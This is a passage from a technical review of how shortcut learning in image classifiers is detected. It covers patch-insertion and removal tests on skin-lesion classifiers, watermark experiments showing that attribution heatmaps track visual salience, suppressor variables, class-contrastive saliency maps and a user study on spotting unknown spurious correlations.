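*CAMEO* (2026) instead attributes a bright ruler to the heatmap method, which responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. The study used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on a related dataset called HAM10000, where many images have a ruler in the upper right corner. It then set the top right of every heatmap to zero, which hides the ruler whether or not the classifier relies on it. A ruler could be bright because the classifier relies on it or because the heatmap method responds to its edges, and only changing the image can show which.

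### Painting patches out and pasting them in

One way to change the images is to hide the lesion and see how well a classifier still performs. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained a model on images with no information about the lesion, and it still scored above a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. The rest of the image therefore contains enough information to predict the label, but a model that can see the lesion may not use that information to the same extent.

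A follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), suggests that models rely less on the rest of the image when they are trained on images that show the lesion. Erasing the background reduced performance by 4.8% for models trained on ordinary images and by 11.3% for models trained on images with the lesion hidden by a large box.

Nauta and colleagues tested the patches directly by running two intervention tests on a trained network. They trained the network, a standard VGG16, on 80% of their images and kept the rest for testing. They classified an image as malignant if the network gave cancer a probability of at least 0.4, a low threshold chosen to miss fewer cancers.

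In the first test, the researchers removed patches from benign images. They used a second network, which fills holes in pictures, to replace each patch with artificial skin. They trained this network on images without patches so that it would learn to paint only skin. They also enlarged the patch outlines, because any coloured rim left outside the outline could lead the network to repaint the patch.

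Removing the patch moved the prediction towards "malignant" in 99.7% of these images. The predicted probability of cancer changed by 0.268 on average, and 21.1% of the images crossed the threshold. The classifier's specificity, the share of benign images it gets right, fell from 0.999 to 0.788.

The second test pasted patches from benign images into malignant ones. The researchers discarded images in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492. The classifier's predicted probability of cancer fell in 98.9% of them, and the average change was 0.462. Sensitivity, the share of malignant images the classifier gets right, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The patch changed the answer to "benign" for 69.5% of the images, or about 78% of those the classifier had got right before.

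Removing the patch left the classifier's answer unchanged for 78.8% of the patched benign images, so it didn't need the patch to reach those answers. But inserting a patch usually overrode the evidence of the lesion. A classifier can therefore do well on the removal test and badly on the insertion test. Failing the insertion test matters more in a clinic, where someone may put a patch next to a lesion before anyone knows whether it is cancer.

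The average changes in probability are not a fair comparison of the patch's strength in the two tests, because the same change in class scores moves the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Suppose removing the patch raises the probability of cancer from 1% to 28% in one image, and inserting it lowers the probability from 70% to 24% in another. The second change in probability is larger, but the difference between the two class scores changes by about 3.7 in the first image and only 2.0 in the second.

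### Checking the edits themselves

An edit can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Artificial skin might itself make a malignant prediction more likely, or a pasted patch might hide something important. Nauta and colleagues checked both possibilities.

To test whether the artificial skin itself affected predictions, they painted it over random ovals in images that had never had a patch. Sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.902 to 0.870, and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559, so the painting pushed predictions slightly towards "benign". Removing a patch pushed them towards "malignant", so the painting can't explain that result.

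The random ovals changed the predictions strongly for a few images. In many of these, the oval covered part of the lesion. In a small number, it covered ruler markings, and the predicted probability of cancer fell by at least 0.2. These cases accidentally tested the effect of removing rulers, and they support the view that classifiers trained on this archive use rulers, although the researchers don't say how many such cases there were.

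To test whether the pasted patches hid something important, the researchers filled the same areas with artificial skin instead. The large drops in the probability of cancer disappeared, so the patches themselves had caused them.

The researchers then painted the patches out of the training images and trained the classifier again. The table shows the share of each group of test images that the original and retrained classifiers each got right.

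| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch painted out | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Benign, never had a patch | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Malignant, unedited | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Removing patches had almost no effect on the retrained classifier, as expected. But inserting them reduced its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, even though it had seen no patches in training. Nauta and colleagues suggest that a patch is so unlike the training images that it makes the prediction unreliable.

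Inserting patches reduced sensitivity by about 70 percentage points in the original classifier and by 33 in the retrained one, so nearly half of the original fall might have happened without any learned link between patches and benign moles. Subtracting one fall from the other gives only a rough estimate of the shortcut's effect, because the two classifiers may react differently to an unfamiliar object. An insertion test still needs this kind of comparison, because without it the whole fall would look like the effect of the shortcut.

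### Patched images are easier

The table's third row shows that the patched images were easier to classify even with their patches painted out, so the patches explain only part of the difference in accuracy. The original classifier got 99.9% of patched benign images right but only 53.7% of benign images that never had a patch, a gap of 46 percentage points. When the researchers painted the patches out, accuracy fell by 21 points but was still 25 points higher than on images that never had one.

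The origin of the images suggests why. The patched images show moles on children's backs. The study's researchers selected these moles by size or at random, not because they looked suspicious. Other benign images in the archive come from collections such as "Moles and melanomas", in which every lesion had a biopsy, and doctors don't usually biopsy a mole that is obviously harmless.

Finding patches in nearly all of the most confident benign predictions is therefore weaker evidence that the patches made the classifier confident. The retrained classifier got 99.9% of patched benign images right and 58.6% of the others, so patched images would probably fill the top of its list too. Yet painting out those patches changed its probabilities by only 0.044 on average. An auditor who only counted patches in the top images would find the same fault in both classifiers.

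Rieger and colleagues report consistent results. A network they trained without patched images had an AUC of 0.88 on test images without patches and 0.93 on the whole test set, compared with 0.87 and 0.93 for the network trained on all the images. Including patched images in the test set therefore raised the AUC even for the network trained without them. The patched images may be easier to classify, but the unfamiliar patches could also have lowered the predicted probability of cancer, as they did in the retrained classifier.

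As with the horse classifier, the almost identical scores would not have revealed the shortcut.

These images may be "easier" for reasons other than a more harmless-looking lesion. A photograph with its patch painted out still shows a child's skin and comes from the same study. A classifier could use either as a shortcut, and the removal test would not detect it.

### Testing for dependence without editing images

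Reimers and colleagues looked for shortcuts without changing any images. The simplest approach would be to check whether a classifier's output goes together with the area of the patches. But any accurate classifier would show such a link, because all the patched images are benign. They therefore asked whether the link remains among images with the same label:

$$X \not\perp\!\!\!\perp \hat{Y} \mid Y$$

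Here $X$ is the area covered by patches, $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's output and $Y$ is the true label. The formula means that $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ are statistically dependent when $Y$ is held fixed. By this method's criterion, the classifier uses the patches if benign images with larger patches get systematically different outputs from other benign images.

The researchers applied three tests of dependence and used the majority result. The first measures the straight-line relationship after subtracting the average for each label, and the researchers shuffled the values 1,000 times to estimate how strong a relationship chance would produce. The second checks whether a decision tree can predict one quantity from the other, and the third can detect curved relationships.

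They tested models based on two successful designs from the ISIC challenges. By majority vote, 22 of the 23 classifiers used the patches. Eight of the 23 were outputs of a single model, one for each type of lesion, so the 23 results are not independent. By the same tests, 20 of the 23 used the patient's age. All nine melanoma classifiers from one of the designs used the patches alongside two medically relevant features that dermatologists also use, the asymmetry and border of the lesion.

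As a check, the researchers tested four features that should be nearly useless, such as the angle of the lesion in the picture. The majority vote was positive in only 2 of 92 cases. Both involved an image's position in the archive. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers there, so even these two results may reflect a real dependence on the source.

Fixing the label doesn't remove the problem of easier images. A classifier that ignored patches but recognised children's moles as harmless would give patched benign images lower probabilities of cancer than other benign images, and could therefore test positive for using patches. Reimers and colleagues reduced this risk by using the archive's first 10,000 images for the patch test. More than 9,000 of these came from the children's study, so most of the comparison was between images from the same source. Their method gives only a yes-or-no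 answer for each feature. Its main advantage over heatmaps is that it works for features with no location in the image, such as age.

### Blending a patch in gradually

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, returned to insertion but made it gradual. They blended a patch into a melanoma image in small steps and recorded the classifier's output at each one. Their score is the average size of the change:

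$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left|\frac{\partial F(I_x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $I_x$ is the image with the patch blended in at strength $x$, $F$ is the classifier's output, and $n$ is the number of steps. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step. Because the formula ignores the direction of each change, it also detects an effect that rises and then falls back, which a comparison of the first and last images would miss. To rule out random fluctuation, the method shuffles the order of the outputs 10,000 times and checks whether the real order gives an unusual score.

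The researchers trained each of four kinds of network twice to tell harmless moles from melanomas, once with patches on half of the harmless moles and once without any patched images. They then blended five patches into each of ten melanoma images. For ResNet18, a common convolutional network, the score was 0.00531 after training with patches and 0.00061 without them. The other networks showed the same pattern.

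On average, the predictions of all three convolutional networks trained with patches changed to "harmless". The fourth network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares. It reacted less, with a score of 0.00208, and its prediction did not change on average. It also lost the least accuracy on test images without patches, about 4 percentage points compared with 6 to 8 for the others. With one transformer and ten images, these results only hint that transformers learn the patch shortcut less strongly.

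The networks trained without patches hardly reacted to them, unlike the retrained classifier of Nauta and colleagues. Differences in training may explain this. Nauta and colleagues adjusted only the last layers of a network trained on ImageNet, while Penzel and Denzler fine-tuned theirs for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Penzel and Denzler also found that the ImageNet networks, before any training on skin images, were more sensitive to patches than the ones trained on unpatched skin. The difference was about eightfold for the transformer and negligible for ResNet18. Keeping a network's ImageNet features may therefore preserve a reaction to blocks of colour that further training would weaken.

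The choice of images could also matter. Penzel and Denzler used only melanomas that the networks trained with and without patches had both classified correctly. This may have left out borderline images whose predictions change easily.

### The patches as a test case in 2026

Researchers now use the patches to test methods for correcting classifiers. Rieger and colleagues released outlines of the patches, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) uses these outlines to mark the areas a classifier should ignore. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses the patches as its real-world example and replaces them by hand with clean skin from elsewhere in the image.

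In *S²COPE* (2026), finding the patches was easier than stopping the classifier from relying on them. The system generates descriptions of what appears in a set of images, and on 29,967 ISIC images it produced phrases such as "green circular patch" without being told about the patches. *S²COPE* then used these descriptions to filter out images with artefacts and retrained the classifier. Inserting a patch caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant images that the classifier had got right before the filtering, and on 59.9% afterwards.

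The filter missed about one in six of the images with artefacts, so some patches remained in the training data. The classifier was also a small addition to a large model with fixed weights, much as in the experiment by Nauta and colleagues, so part of the remaining error may again be a reaction to an unfamiliar object. Training a classifier with no patched images would show how large that part is.

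All the classifiers in these experiments were research models trained on public images, so the results don't show how often a patch would mislead a system in clinical use. Removal tests also require someone to identify and outline the artefact in each image, which Nauta and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. The outlines that Wegley and colleagues published in November 2026 would allow similar tests for ink, rulers and dark corners. They don't cover the coloured patches, although Reimers and colleagues report that the same 2019 dataset contains them.

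## What a heatmap responds to

Like the rulers in the skin-lesion images, the copyright tag in the horse pictures could be bright in a heatmap just because it has sharp edges. Its relevance disappeared from the heatmap when the researchers edited the tag out, but the same would happen to the output of an edge detector, which doesn't involve a classifier.

### One watermark in three training sets

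In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on three versions of one dataset, so that a watermark was a shortcut in only one of them. They started with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and laid a pale, translucent logo with text across the top of some. In the shortcut version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, and in the third version no picture did. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random starting points for each of five random splits of the data.

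The table shows the average AUC of each kind of model on each kind of test set.

| Model trained on | Shortcut test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut version | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced version | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The shortcut model clearly used the watermark, because its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Its AUC fell less on pictures without watermarks, probably because a missing watermark shifts all their scores towards "cat" and leaves much of their ranking unchanged. The balanced model did equally well on all three test sets.

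If heatmaps show what a model has learned, the watermark should be much brighter for the shortcut model than for the balanced one. To check this, the researchers made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They then ran five attribution methods on both copies: Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, Deconvolution (which passes only positive signals back from the score to the pixels) and Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the picture). Their measure is the relative importance of the watermark:

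$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average of } |a_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average of } |a_i| \text{ over all pixels}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the value the method gives pixel $i$. A result of 1 means the watermark is as bright in the heatmap as the average pixel, and 2 means twice as bright. The researchers also applied the measure to the output of a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours. The averages over cats and dogs for pictures with the watermark were as follows.

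| Method | Shortcut model | Balanced model | Model trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP (ε variant) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP (αβ variant) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter (uses no model) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Every method highlighted the watermark for every model, and most of the values for the balanced model match the edge filter's. Across all three models, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the model came from the shortcut version or the balanced version explained only 2% to 3%.

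The 3% figure somewhat understates how informative heatmaps are, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, while an auditor who has noticed a watermark is looking at pictures that have one. For those pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the difference between the two models explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for the αβ variant of LRP, which is still a weak signal. If the values follow bell curves and an auditor compares one Integrated Gradients heatmap from each model, the watermark will be brighter for the shortcut model about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

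The comparison with the third model is worse for the audit, because that model's heatmaps highlighted the watermark most even though it was trained without watermarks. By the same calculation, its heatmap would be brighter than the shortcut model's about 90% of the time. The heatmaps may not be at fault, since the watermark did affect the third model's predictions. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had watermarks, much as pasted patches disturbed a skin-lesion classifier trained without them. A highlight can therefore correctly show that a model responds to a feature and still mislead readers about what the model learned.

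Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, meaning how strongly something stands out in the picture itself, was the main cause of the highlights. They don't rule out smaller contributions from what the model learned and from the watermark's novelty.

### Brightness and the colour scale

A pale watermark both brightens the picture and adds edges to it. To find out which change the heatmaps responded to, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour scale, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures still showed the same content, and the retrained models performed almost exactly as before. The shortcut model still relied on the watermark, with an AUC of 0.92 on the shortcut test set and 0.78 on the balanced one.

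However, adding the watermark now made that region less important in the heatmaps from Gradient SHAP and the ε variant of LRP for all three models. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the shortcut and balanced models. Deconvolution and the αβ variant of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance.

The likely reason is that Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, normally an image of zeros. On the usual scale a pale watermark is far from zero, so the method multiplies its gradients by a large number. On the reversed scale the watermark is close to zero, so even a pixel that strongly affects the score gets a low value in the heatmap. The basic LRP formula also includes the input value, so a pixel close to zero receives little relevance.

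Some real artefacts are dark, such as the corners of many skin-lesion images. If black is zero and the baseline is black, Integrated Gradients will give those corners almost no importance even if the classifier depends on them.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a shortcut that affects the whole picture. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the shortcut version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The shortcut model's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on the balanced test set, a much larger drop than the watermark caused.

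A dark picture was as good a clue to "animal" as a light one was to "vehicle", so the methods should have given lightness more importance in both kinds of picture for the shortcut model. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, for all three models. The gap was wider for the shortcut model, so training had some effect. Only deconvolution behaved as a method that reflects learning should. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures for the shortcut model, and showed no noticeable difference for the other two. But in the watermark experiment, it was no better than the other methods at distinguishing the shortcut model from the balanced one.

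### Features that help without predicting the label

The balanced model may have had a good reason to use the watermark. Suppose a classifier sees only two pixels. One is on the animal, and its value is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The other is on the background, and its value is 0. A watermark, equally common on dogs and cats, adds 3 to both pixels.

| Picture | Animal pixel | Background pixel | Animal minus background |
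|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dog with watermark | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat with watermark | 2 | 3 | −1 |

No cut-off on the animal pixel alone separates the classes, because a cat with a watermark has a higher value (2) than a dog without one (1). Subtracting the background pixel separates them, so the best classifier gives that pixel a weight of −1, even though it is useless alone for telling dogs from cats.

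Statisticians use the term "suppressor variable" for a feature that is unrelated to the label but that a model can use to remove irrelevant variation from a feature that is related to it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts the reading for the patient's age. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the main one could be suppressor variables in photographs.

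Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out how large the weight should be in a more general case. The first feature is the label plus noise, and the second is only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

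The suppressor gets zero weight only if its noise is uncorrelated with the first feature's noise. If the two are correlated and the suppressor's noise is small enough compared with the first feature's, the suppressor gets a larger weight than the first feature, which carries all the information.

Heatmaps reproduce these weights. For the dog with the watermark, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros and the basic form of LRP both give the animal pixel 4 and the background pixel −3. These add up to the score of 1, as they should, but a heatmap of absolute values would be almost as bright on the background as on the animal. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) among other methods with this property.

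Whether this is an error depends on what the heatmap is for. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically related to the label. A heatmap meant to describe the model's calculation can reasonably highlight the background pixel, because the calculation uses it. But someone auditing for shortcuts needs to know whether the model treats the watermark as evidence for a class, and here it doesn't. If the auditor made this classifier ignore the background pixel, it would perform worse.

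A careless intervention test gives the same false alarm. If an auditor sets only the background pixel to 0 in the watermarked cat picture, the score changes from −1 to 2 and the classifier outputs "dog". Haufe and colleagues make this objection to tests that delete the highlighted features and measure the loss of accuracy. Removing the watermark from both pixels leaves the score at −1. The edit therefore has to remove the whole artefact, including any part that overlaps the object, not just the pixels the heatmap marks.

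Some attribution methods exclude suppressors. The simplest, called Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the model's output. In the two-pixel example, the output is 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, with or without the watermark, so Pattern gives the background pixel zero but not the animal pixel. However, Pattern would also mark a feature that the model ignores if that feature happened to vary with the output. The original method is for linear models, and Haufe and colleagues describe two newer versions for non-linear ones.

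It is unclear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many methods, including LRP and SHAP, treated suppressors as important, but it says the effect on real applications is hard to estimate. Suppression doesn't seem to have been the main cause in the cat and dog experiment. If it had been, the watermark would have been brighter for the balanced model than for the model trained without watermarks, but it was dimmer.

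### How far these results reach

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution, which discards information that could have distinguished their models. In the two-pixel example, the watermark adds 3 to the animal pixel's contribution and subtracts 3 from the background pixel's, so its total effect is zero. If the model treated the watermark as evidence for "dog", the total would be positive. An auditor could add up the signed values with and without the watermark, and for Integrated Gradients the difference between the two sums would almost exactly equal the change in the model's output. But anyone who has both versions of the picture can compare the two outputs directly, without a heatmap.

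The measure is also relative to the average pixel, so it doesn't show whether the watermark was brighter than the cat or dog, as the researchers acknowledge. An auditor who saw a bright animal and a slightly dimmer watermark might reach a milder conclusion than the averages suggest.

The researchers trained small networks, with three convolutional layers, on 6,720 pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. They used the attribution methods' default settings. They did not test Grad-CAM, which produced most of the skin-lesion heatmaps. Grad-CAM works on the last feature maps and does not multiply by pixel values, so the results for the reversed colour scale may not apply to it.

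The shortcut was also imperfect, since a model that looked only at the watermark would be right 80% of the time. A model that depends completely on an artefact might produce a clearer heatmap. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested such models in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They randomly assigned one of two labels to photographs of similar bird species, so that the birds did not help predict the label, and then added an artefact to every picture with one of the labels. The artefact could be a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Of the 100 larger networks they trained, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy on test pictures, which they could only do by using the artefact.

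Nearly all of the heatmap should then fall on the area where the artefact can appear. None of the five methods tested, which included Grad-CAM, achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, with 69% of the heatmap on an area that covered 40% of the picture. That made the area about 1.7 times as bright as the average pixel, out of a possible 2.5. Gradient SHAP also gave 1.7 for the watermark in the balanced cat and dog model, where the watermark was not evidence for either class. The two studies used different networks, artefacts and versions of SHAP, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, it shows that a region's brightness is a poor measure of how much a model depends on it.

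Zhou and colleagues also point out that a model can use the absence of a mark. The cat and dog watermark was always in the same place, so the shortcut model used an empty strip at the top as evidence for "cat". The heatmaps barely showed this. On pictures without a watermark, Integrated Gradients made the strip 1.1 times as bright as average for the shortcut model and 1.2 times for the model trained without watermarks.

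*Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) is more favourable to heatmaps. It reports quantitative evidence that they detect biases in the data, whether a bias is confined to one spot or spread over the picture. In one experiment, however, the classifiers relied mainly on the features of one class. The heatmaps for the other class still looked convincing because they highlighted the right places, but a test that disturbed the highlighted pixels did not confirm that those pixels mattered. The paper advises against judging heatmaps by eye alone.

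Heatmaps therefore contain some information about what a model uses. Clark and colleagues' results are strongest as evidence against reading a single heatmap on its own, which is what people do in most audits.

### A cougar behind wires

Even a heatmap that correctly reflects the model can be ambiguous, because one bright region may contain two things. Singla and Feizi show a picture where the heatmap for one internal feature covers both a cougar and some wires. The feature is a core feature of the class if it responds to the cougar, and a shortcut if it responds to the wires.

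To find out, they used a feature attack, which changes the picture little by little in whatever way most increases the internal feature. The changes brought out the wires, so the feature responded to wires. In another example the heatmap was enough, because it highlighted the ground but not the water or sky.

The feature attack gives recognisable pictures only for adversarially robust models, which are trained to withstand small worst-case changes to the input. In an ordinary network, it tends to produce noise. An auditor with an ordinary network could instead paint out the wires and compare the scores, though painting out thin wires in front of an animal is harder than painting out a patch on bare skin.

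### Contrasting rival classes

A region can also be bright because it raises the scores of several classes. A heatmap usually shows what affects one class score, but the classifier's answer depends on the differences between scores. The round body of a cup may raise the "beer glass" score as much as the "coffee mug" score, in which case it doesn't affect the choice between them.

*CASE* (2025) measured how much the most important pixels overlap when the same heatmap method explains two different classes on the same picture. It tested five methods on four kinds of network and two datasets, and most failed to distinguish between competing classes, even when the classes were largely unrelated. It proposes subtracting the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the model often confuses it with.

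Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, propose a correction that works on top of existing methods. It starts by computing a heatmap for each class in a chosen set. At every pixel, a softmax then turns the values for the different classes into shares that add up to one:

$$M_c(i,j) = \frac{e^{H_c(i,j)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{H_k(i,j)/0.1}}$$

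$H_c(i,j)$ is the value of pixel $(i,j)$ in the heatmap for class $c$. Dividing by 0.1 exaggerates the differences between classes. The method keeps a pixel only if the class's share is at least 0.01 above an equal share, and multiplies the pixel's original value by that share.

Suppose a pixel on the cup's body has a value of 0.8 for both "coffee mug" and "beer glass". Each class gets a share of 0.5, which does not exceed an equal share, so the pixel disappears from both heatmaps. If a pixel on the handle has a value of 0.8 for the mug and 0.5 for the glass, the mug's share is 0.95 and the pixel keeps a value of 0.76 in the mug's heatmap. In the researchers' example of these two classes, the ordinary heatmaps were nearly identical, while the corrected heatmap for the mug emphasised the handle.

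The result depends on which classes are in the set. If the set includes a third class for which the body of the cup has a value of 0.1, the mug and the glass each get a share of about 0.5, well above one third, so the body stays in both heatmaps. The researchers suggest choosing classes that suit the task, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the most and least probable classes.

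They tested the method on grids of four unrelated ImageNet photographs, measuring what share of the heatmap for each class fell on the right photograph. A heatmap spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25. With ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.42 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that blocks negative signals, gained the most, rising from 0.35 to 0.89. For a vision transformer the average gain was 0.12, half the average for ResNet-50. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the 2026 revision of the paper, extends the tests to 18 attribution methods and seven kinds of network, and reports improvements of up to a factor of two.

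Gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. On COCO scenes, the share of the heatmap that fell on the object rose by 0.04 on average, and from 0.15 to 0.18 for Grad-CAM. The researchers also tested faithfulness by blurring a picture and restoring the pixels the heatmap highlighted. The corrected heatmaps did slightly better than the originals for ResNet-50, but the same or worse for the transformer. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the test, which favours heatmaps that cover the whole object.

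The deletion examples are more relevant to an audit. One picture shows a zebra and a bison, and the model's confidence in "zebra" was 1.00. Deleting the pixels that Guided Backpropagation marked for "bison" reduced that confidence to 0.00, so the bison heatmap must have included much of what the model used to recognise the zebra. Deleting the pixels that the corrected heatmap marked for "bison" left the confidence in "zebra" at 0.97.

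None of these tests involved a known shortcut, and the COCO test would penalise a heatmap for correctly marking one outside the object. Contrasting classes should help when an artefact is bright in every class's heatmap merely because it stands out, but it could also hide a real shortcut. If a classifier uses water to recognise two kinds of duck, water raises both scores, and comparing the ducks removes it from both heatmaps. An auditor would have to include a land bird in the comparison to see that the classifier uses water.

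### Testing a highlighted artefact

When a heatmap highlights an artefact, the model may be relying on it, but this needs testing. The easiest check is to run an edge filter on the same pictures. If the filter marks the artefact as strongly as the heatmap does, the highlight adds little to what the picture already shows. An artefact that is dim in the heatmap also needs testing if there is another reason to suspect it, such as finding it mostly in one class.

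Another check is to compare the heatmap with one from a control model that had no reason to learn the shortcut. In the cat and dog experiment, a control trained on pictures without the artefact highlighted the watermark more than the shortcut model did, so the comparison would have been misleading. A control trained with the artefact spread evenly over the classes avoids the effect of novelty. Even then, Integrated Gradients made the watermark only slightly brighter for the shortcut model, at 1.8 times the average compared with 1.7 for the control.

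The models' predictions distinguished them much better. On the balanced test set, the shortcut model had an AUC of 0.79 and the balanced model 0.89. An auditor who can't retrain the network can still add the artefact to pictures of every class and record which way the scores move. They should move towards the class that the artefact accompanied in training if the model has learned the shortcut, but should hardly change if it has learned to subtract a watermark. As with the skin patches, the auditor needs a control model or a comparison with other unfamiliar objects of similar size and colour to check that the model isn't just reacting to an unfamiliar object.

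## Shortcuts that are unknown, absent from the sample or have no location

An auditor can test whether a model relies on an artefact by adding it to pictures of every class, but only if they already suspect that artefact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether heatmaps help an auditor who doesn't. Their example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

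### Tags, stripes and blur

The researchers used three datasets: hand X-rays in five age categories, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background as artefacts. Each artefact appeared in only one class. For example, the only hand X-rays with the tag were those of children who had not reached puberty.

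To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they defined a spurious score:

$$P\big(\text{model assigns } x^{+} \text{ to class } j \;\big|\; \text{model does not assign } x \text{ to class } j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the artefact, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the artefact added, and $j$ is the class that the artefact accompanied in training. The score comes from an insertion test, like pasting coloured patches into pictures of melanomas. The researchers counted a model as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. Their results therefore concern very strong shortcuts.

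They then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On the scale they adopted, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. Some comparisons use an ideal heatmap, which highlights only the artefact. The table gives the results for the tag when the heatmap is the plain gradient of the class score.

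| What the measure is for | Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Shortcut model on images with the tag, and the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Unknown shortcut | Shortcut model and clean model, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| False alarm | Shortcut model and clean model, on images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| False alarm | Clean model on images with the tag, and the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

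The measure for unknown shortcuts uses images without the tag because it represents the case where an auditor has only such images. A high value would mean the shortcut model's heatmaps look normal.

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, as one would expect if heatmaps respond to whatever stands out in a picture. For the dogs, the clean model's heatmaps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the shortcut model's (0.71). Guided Backpropagation scored highest for known shortcuts, at 0.76 to 0.88, but its heatmaps for clean models were also close to the ideal, at 0.61 to 0.81.

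Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, and it gave no false positives for clean models. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for shortcut and clean models were not significantly different. The user therefore has to think of the tag before TCAV can detect it.

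The researchers also considered finding concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

The other kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. If the test image has a tag and the model relies on tags, the top-ranked training images have tags too. But an auditor has to choose a tagged test image and then notice what those training images share.

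### The blinded study

To study how people interpret these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge models that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals but did not warn the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. The table shows the median ratings.

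| Explanation | Not told, clean model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, clean model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the shortcut model. Among informed participants, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

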